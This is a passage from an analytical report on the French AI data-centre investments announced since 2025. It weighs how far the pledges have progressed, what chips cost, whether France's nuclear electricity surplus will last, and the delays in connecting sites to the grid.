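Mistral, the only customer named so far, secured up to 200 MW on 1 June. That could be most of the first phase, or all of it if the second and third buildings are at the small end of the range. This is good for French access to computing power, but it is weaker evidence of outside demand because Mistral is also a shareholder.

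### Fluidstack and the site at Bosquel

Fluidstack, which rents out AI computing, set out plans in its February 2025 memorandum for a 1 GW supercomputer with close to 500,000 AI chips. The first phase was to start operating in 2026. In March 2026 the company reportedly withdrew from the site at Bosquel. It had signed only a memorandum, so withdrawing may not have cost it much.

SoftBank and Sesterce's joint venture now has the Bosquel site. A gigawatt is still in prospect there, but up to five years later than Fluidstack's first date, because SoftBank's first phase runs to 2031. The running total of roughly €190 billion includes two pledges for this site, so Fluidstack's €10 billion should be subtracted.

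### Mistral at Bruyères-le-Châtel

Fluidstack also left Mistral's 44 MW data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and Mistral continued the project without it. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*).

This project is far smaller than Fouju or Bosquel, but lenders have committed money for a stated number of chips, which neither of the larger projects is known to have secured. If Mistral installs them all, it will have more than twice as many AI chips on one site as GENCI's national machines had in total in 2025, and the chips will be newer. The project missed its original target of summer 2025, and Mistral closed the loan about nine months after that. None of the coverage cited here reports that the site has opened.

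By August 2026, Mistral had sold multi-year units of its future computing capacity to the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such advance sales make it easier to borrow, but the planned gigawatt is about 23 times the power of the Bruyères site.

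### What Mistral's loan implies for the larger pledges

The loan works out at about $60,000 per chip. At that price, the 500,000 chips in Fluidstack's memorandum would cost $30 billion, or about €26 billion, before any spending on land or buildings. The €10 billion announced for the first phase would have bought fewer than 200,000. That sum often appeared alongside the gigawatt and the 500,000 chips, but it would have paid for perhaps a third of a project that size.

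Fouju's figures are more consistent. At Mistral's price per chip, the €35 billion for equipment would buy around 670,000 chips. A site using 1,200 MW could power about 630,000 if each needed 1.9 kilowatts, as in the evroc design. The two estimates are close enough to make €50 billion a reasonable price for the full campus, but they are not evidence that anyone will pay it.

The comparison is rough. The loan may also cover servers and networking, and Mistral may have added its own money, which would make the true cost per chip higher. A buyer of half a million chips would also expect a discount. GENCI paid only a little over half as much per chip for Jean Zay's older H100s, including equipment. Even at that price, Fluidstack's 500,000 chips would have cost about €14 billion, more than the €10 billion.

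### Brookfield and Data4

Brookfield's pledge is harder to track because it is a spending programme covering several years and kinds of asset. The data-centre part runs mainly through its company Data4, which reportedly has a large site near Cambrai, in northern France. The increase to €30 billion in June 2026 suggests that Brookfield still wants to invest in France, but it is not evidence of construction. Brookfield has not published a breakdown by site, so there is no way to tell how much of the €30 billion is assigned to specific sites, or whether those sites have permits.

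### How much of the €109 billion has moved

No official count tracks how much of the money has moved from each step to the next. In its January 2026 tally of secured sites, the ministry counted investors rather than euros, so Telehouse's €0.4 billion pledge counted the same as the UAE's €50 billion pledge.

If cost is proportional to computing power, the three Fouju buildings with permits represent about €10–16 billion of the €50 billion pledged. The other eight have a connection contract and a place in the local plan, but no permission to operate. The Fouju and Fluidstack pledges total €60 billion, of which roughly a sixth to a quarter has permits and another sixth was lost when Fluidstack left.

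The remaining pledges may be doing better or worse than the big campuses, which are unusual in needing new high-voltage equipment, attracting lawsuits and depending on tenants who have not signed. Digital Realty, Equinix and Telehouse are expanding businesses that already have customers, so a larger share of their plans will probably get built, but their three pledges total only about €7 billion.

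The February 2025 list also omits some projects being built, including the data centre that Nebius plans to open at Béthune, near Lille, at the end of 2026. Nebius raised another €250 million for the site in October (Mestayer, 2026, *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center*). It presented the project at Choose France only in June, so work must have been well under way before the government counted it as a pledge.

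## Nuclear electricity and the grid: the case for "plug, baby, plug"

Macron's main argument for building data centres in France was electricity. In his speech to the summit on 10 February 2025, he mentioned "a good friend in the other part of the ocean", meaning Trump, whose slogan for oil and gas was "drill, baby, drill". He said France had no need to drill: "it's just 'plug, baby, plug'. Electricity is available ..."

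The slogan rests on four claims: that France has low-carbon electricity to spare, that the surplus will last, that new sites can connect quickly, and that this will attract AI companies. The evidence is strong for the first claim and weaker for each one after it.

*Plug Baby Plug* (Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages, 2026) is the fullest statement of the supporters' case. It contains 19 proposals from a working group that the government launched. Officials advised on what was feasible but did not arbitrate between proposals, so the report is best read as the industry's view.

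### The surplus today

France has electricity to spare. Macron told the summit that the country had exported 90 TWh the year before, which is about right once imports are subtracted. He also said that nuclear power supplies more than 75% of French electricity, but that figure was out of date, and the share is now closer to two thirds. In 2025 the reactors produced about 373 TWh, net exports were about 92 TWh, and electricity generation in France emitted about 20 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Critics accept the general picture. The Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026) puts the low-carbon share of 2025 output above 95%.

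Weak demand explains part of the surplus. According to RTE's *Bilan prévisionnel 2025* (2025), consumption has not recovered since the energy crisis, although it did rebound in 2021 after the pandemic. RTE now considers that France has entered a phase of "overcapacity", and the working group quotes its view that the sectors expected to electrify no longer risk coming into conflict.

The Shift Project points out, however, that exported electricity earns money and reduces emissions elsewhere in Europe when it replaces fossil generation. If a data centre near Paris uses power that would have gone to Germany, a German gas or coal plant may have to run longer. The figure of 20 grams per kilowatt-hour would then understate the data centre's effect on emissions.

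Supporters reply that more than half of the electricity behind France's digital consumption is already used abroad, generally on dirtier grids. ADEME, the French environment agency, expects that share to reach two thirds on current trends. The connected European grid offsets much of the carbon saving from moving servers to France, because a server moved from Frankfurt to Paris frees power in Germany but reduces French exports to Germany by about the same amount. The saving is largest when the cross-border lines are full and France has more low-carbon power than it can sell.

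### How long it might last

Data centres drawing 10 GW all year would use 87.6 TWh, almost all of France's 2025 electricity surplus. Developers have reserved about twice that capacity, but data centres draw far less power than their connections allow, and many of the projects will never open.

Figures for existing sites give some idea of the first effect. Enedis, which runs most of the local distribution network, had about 400 data centres in operation in 2025, with 0.9 GW of connected power, according to RTE's *Tableau de bord de suivi de l’électrification* (2026). They used about 3 TWh in 2024, an average draw of 0.34 GW, or a little over a third of the connected power. ADEME's count, cited in slides by Baldassin, Urvoy-Keller and Lopez Pacheco (2026), is 350 data centres with 2.6 GW installed and annual consumption of 8.26 TWh, again a little over a third. The two counts differ by a factor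 of almost three in power and energy, so they must define a data centre differently. Baldassin and his co-authors also warn that there are no statistics based on actual consumption.

At the same ratio, 10 GW would use about 32 TWh a year. A ratio of 60% may be a fairer guess for AI clusters, which would raise the figure to 53 TWh. If half the projects never opened, consumption would be 26 TWh, less than a third of current net exports.

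Forecasts vary just as widely. In The Shift Project's high trajectory, which assumes that most projects with a right to connect go ahead, data centres use 80 TWh in 2035 and 120 TWh in 2050. Forecasts in an industry barometer that the working group cites are for only 4 to 4.3 GW of commercial data centres by 2035, or at most 38 TWh, although the industry has reserved far more power than that. The barometer's figure seems low if the pledges are serious, because existing data centres, SoftBank's first phase and the Fouju campus would together exceed it.

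How long the surplus lasts also depends heavily on how fast the rest of the economy electrifies. Electricity's share of French energy use has barely changed since the mid-2000s and was 26.6% in 2024, against the 55% that the national low-carbon strategy requires by 2050. The 2.5 million plug-in cars and vans on French roads used 4.9 TWh in 2025, and their number is growing more slowly than even RTE's low scenarios assume. Heat pump sales in 2025 were 19% below those of 2023. The surplus exists partly because France is behind on its climate goals. If France catches up, The Shift Project estimates that transport alone would need around 40 TWh in 2035, and the surplus could be gone by then.

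The two sides disagree less about the next decade than their language suggests. The Shift Project calls the risk of conflict between electricity uses in 2035 "limited", though it becomes significant if renewables grow more slowly than planned. It warns more strongly about 2050, when current trends lead to a deficit unless France builds nuclear plants or renewables very quickly. EDF does not expect the first of its planned new reactors until 2038. The 2050 warning matters because a data centre approved today could easily still be running in the 2040s.

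### Winter evenings and reactor outages

France could have a large electricity surplus over the year and still need imports or gas plants on a cold winter evening. Electricity heats 40% of French homes, and in winter each one-degree drop in temperature adds roughly 2.4 GW to national demand. Demand peaks in the early evening, when there is no solar power and sometimes little wind. Data centres draw power around the clock, so 10 GW of them at 60% load would add 6 GW to that peak, about as much as a 2.5-degree drop in temperature.

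Data centres could help by cutting their consumption at those times. Some AI training can pause for a few hours, and large sites have backup generators, although running them on diesel at the peak would weaken the case for clean power. The working group wants a clear contractual framework for this flexibility, which suggests that operators don't yet have a satisfactory one.

The reactors are also less dependable than suggested by Macron's term "pilotable", which means that their output can be turned up and down on demand. Most of the 57 entered service in the 1980s. In 2022 EDF had to shut many of them to look for corrosion cracks in their pipes, and output fell to about 279 TWh. That was 94 TWh less than in 2025, a gap slightly larger than the entire 2025 surplus. France imported more electricity than it exported in 2022, for the first time in over forty years. A repeat on that scale is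 unlikely, but reactors of similar design and age can develop the same fault at the same time.

### How much power data centres have reserved, and how much they use

Macron's "it's ready" was the least accurate part of the speech. A developer with a large project first asks RTE for an exploratory study and then for a technical and financial proposal. Accepting the proposal reserves the power, and a connection contract follows. Sia Partners' consultancy report *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions de la transition numérique* (2026) says developers apply as early as they can, before they have made a final decision to invest. A reservation is therefore weak evidence that the developer will build.

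Reservations rose from 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), an article on The Shift Project's analysis. The table compares these figures with the ministry's January 2026 count and RTE's figures for its high-voltage grid.

| Data-centre power | GW | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sought by developers | 28.6 | January 2026 |
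| Reserved with RTE | nearly 21 | October 2026 |
| Reserved with RTE | 14 | November 2025 |
| Part of that 14 GW due in service by 2030 | about 7 | November 2025 |
| Projects with both a site and connection commitments | 5.8 | January 2026 |
| New connections that RTE made available | 0.63 | 2022–2025 |
| Highest use by sites connected in 2022–2024 | 0.035 | 2024 |

The last figure is only 35 MW, less than the planned power of Mistral's data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel. It can't be compared directly with the 0.63 GW, some of which became available only in 2025, and RTE notes that data centres can take a long time to reach full load after opening. Still, the new private campuses had barely begun to use the high-voltage grid by then.

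Hydrogen projects show that signed contracts may not soon lead to electricity use. At the end of 2025, companies planning to make hydrogen with electricity held contracts for about 9 GW, but RTE had connected only 0.34 GW, and none of it was operating. Data centres have far more customers, so they will probably do better, but RTE treats its connection dates for both as estimates because developers may delay or drop their projects.

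### Why connections take years

Unused reservations also block other projects. In November 2025 more than 170 industrial projects of all kinds had contracted for over 30 GW from RTE, about three times what French industry currently uses. The working group, which includes the data-centre industry, acknowledges that in most of the areas concerned the grid still has capacity, but early applicants have reserved it and are not ready to use it. LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) reports The Shift Project's warning that data-centre reservations are competing with projects to decarbonise industry. RTE's *Schéma décennal de développement du réseau* (2025) had already calculated that meeting all the requests would raise industry and data-centre consumption from 126 TWh in 2023 to about 310 TWh.

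The problem is worst around Paris. In the most saturated parts of the region, operators wait up to nine years for a grid connection, longer than they need to get permits and build, according to the planning agency Institut Paris Region (cited in Loupia, 2026). The agency partly blames "phantom projects" in RTE's queue. It expects data centres in the region to reach 6.5 to 8 GW of installed power by 2040 (Raby, 2026).

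Elsewhere, equipment is often the limit. A project above 100 MW frequently needs its own substation on the 400-kilovolt network, the highest voltage in France, and building one can take five to seven years. The working group proposes letting some sites tap an existing line instead, which would take two to three years. The temporary tap would last three to five years and supply at most 240 MW, enough to start a gigawatt campus but not to power all of it.

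Long waits could also lead developers to generate their own electricity. No French data centre runs directly on gas today, according to The Shift Project, but several in Ireland had contracts for gas connections in 2025. A French site that ran on gas would lose the low-carbon advantage that justified building it in France.

### Prepared sites and the 2026 law

The government has responded by preparing sites in advance. Macron said that it had identified 35, but only five of them qualified for RTE's fast-track procedure in its first year, and all five had takers by May 2026. The promise of a quick connection is partly borne out at these sites, but even their usual guaranteed dates of 2028 or 2029 are three or four years after Macron said the electricity was "ready". RTE's *Engagement de raccordement* (2026), a standard contract, covers a 700 MW site at the port of Dunkirk, well short of the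 roughly 1.7 GW that SoftBank's plan implies for the town.

EDF is also offering its own land. In February 2025 it had four industrial sites with about 2 GW between them and aimed to add two more by 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. The company said that ready-to-use land with a grid connection would save developers several years. Former power stations suit data centres because heavy power lines already run to them. La Lettre's *EDF prépare ses terrains pour les data centers* (2026) reports that EDF is creating a unit to manage spare land, mainly to convert old fossil-fuel plants into data-centre sites.

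Macron also promised a "Notre-Dame approach" to permits, modelled on the cathedral's rebuilding, with a fixed timetable, simpler procedures and one person in charge. The main legal change came fifteen months later, in the law of 26 May 2026. It allows the government to declare a data centre a "project of major national interest", which speeds up its grid connection and changes to local planning rules.

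Under *Loi n° 2026-403 du 26 mai 2026* (Ministère de la Transition écologique, 2026), the new status does not give a data centre "overriding public interest", the legal standing that a project needs before it can harm protected species. Authorities may still refuse a building permit where water is scarce. A provision allowing taller buildings than local plans permit cannot take effect without a further decree. École de guerre économique (2026), a French business school, argues that the status takes away local councils' power to negotiate. It proposes a compulsory agreement between the state, the local authority and the operator on jobs, waste heat and the publication of consumption figures.

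None of this clears the queue, so RTE plans to replace "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served", which would let a mature project overtake one that exists only on paper. The working group's timetable was for the energy regulator to decide by the end of 2026 and for the rules to apply from early 2027. The queue has since grown to more than 200 projects and about 33 GW, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *Raccordement au réseau*. On Enedis's own network, rules in force since summer 2025 already allow it to reduce connections that are much larger than the customer's actual peak. Its total for data centres fell that year as a result.

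The reform could therefore cut the 21 GW sharply without reducing the computing capacity France eventually gets, and might even increase that capacity if serious projects move up the queue.

### What cheap electricity is worth to an AI company

Until the end of 2025, EDF had to sell up to 100 TWh of nuclear output a year to competing suppliers at €42 per megawatt-hour. With that scheme over, a large user can buy at market prices or negotiate a long-term deal with EDF. Under one option, a nuclear production allocation contract, the customer pays part of the cost in advance and receives a share of what the reactors actually produce. The École de guerre économique recommends this type of contract for data centres. The contracts protect the buyer from swings in market prices but leave it exposed to outages like those of 2022. EDF negotiates the terms privately, so they are hard to compare with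 offers abroad.

As a rough comparison, wholesale electricity in 2024 averaged about €58 per megawatt-hour in France, nearly €80 in Germany and about €36 on the Nordic market. French power is therefore cheaper than German power, but Nordic power is cheaper still and also low-carbon. French data centres pay a reduced electricity tax of €10 per megawatt-hour, and the working group wants to cut it to €3, the rate for other electricity-intensive industries. This would save a 1 GW campus running at full load about €60 million a year.

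These sums are small beside the cost of chips. A saving of €20 per megawatt-hour, about the price gap with Germany, would be worth €210 million a year to the Fouju campus if it used its maximum of 10.5 TWh. That is about 3% of the yearly cost of the €35 billion of equipment planned there, which would be €7 billion if the equipment lasted five years. Whoever pays for the chips should therefore care much more about getting power a year earlier than about a slightly lower price. Electricity prices matter more to a landlord that does not own the computers, and the working group calls electricity the largest expense of data-centre operators.

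The working group similarly concludes that the price of electricity matters less than the general conditions for building, including land, permits and a predictable connection date. These conditions are a better argument for France than cheap electricity, provided the prepared sites get their power on time. The evidence from Bosquel is mixed, since Fluidstack left but a replacement was soon found.

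France's electricity supply does not reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Macron said in the same speech that France would need American and Asian partners to make more chips and "secure our capacities". If Fouju's budget is right, 70% of the money would go on equipment, much of it probably from Nvidia. The US government controls exports of the most advanced chips. Breizh-Info reports that French companies hold only 9% of the power that data centres have reserved. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) cites a European Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will run 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028.

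The location of existing data centres also suggests that customers and networks have mattered more than power. Paris had 683 MW installed at the end of 2024, behind London and Frankfurt, where electricity costs more and is less clean. The wholesale price is the same throughout France, so it doesn't explain why the Paris region had 75–80% of the country's capacity despite its crowded grid. The industry expects that share to fall to 40–50% by 2030 as projects get larger and developers look for regions that can connect them to the grid.
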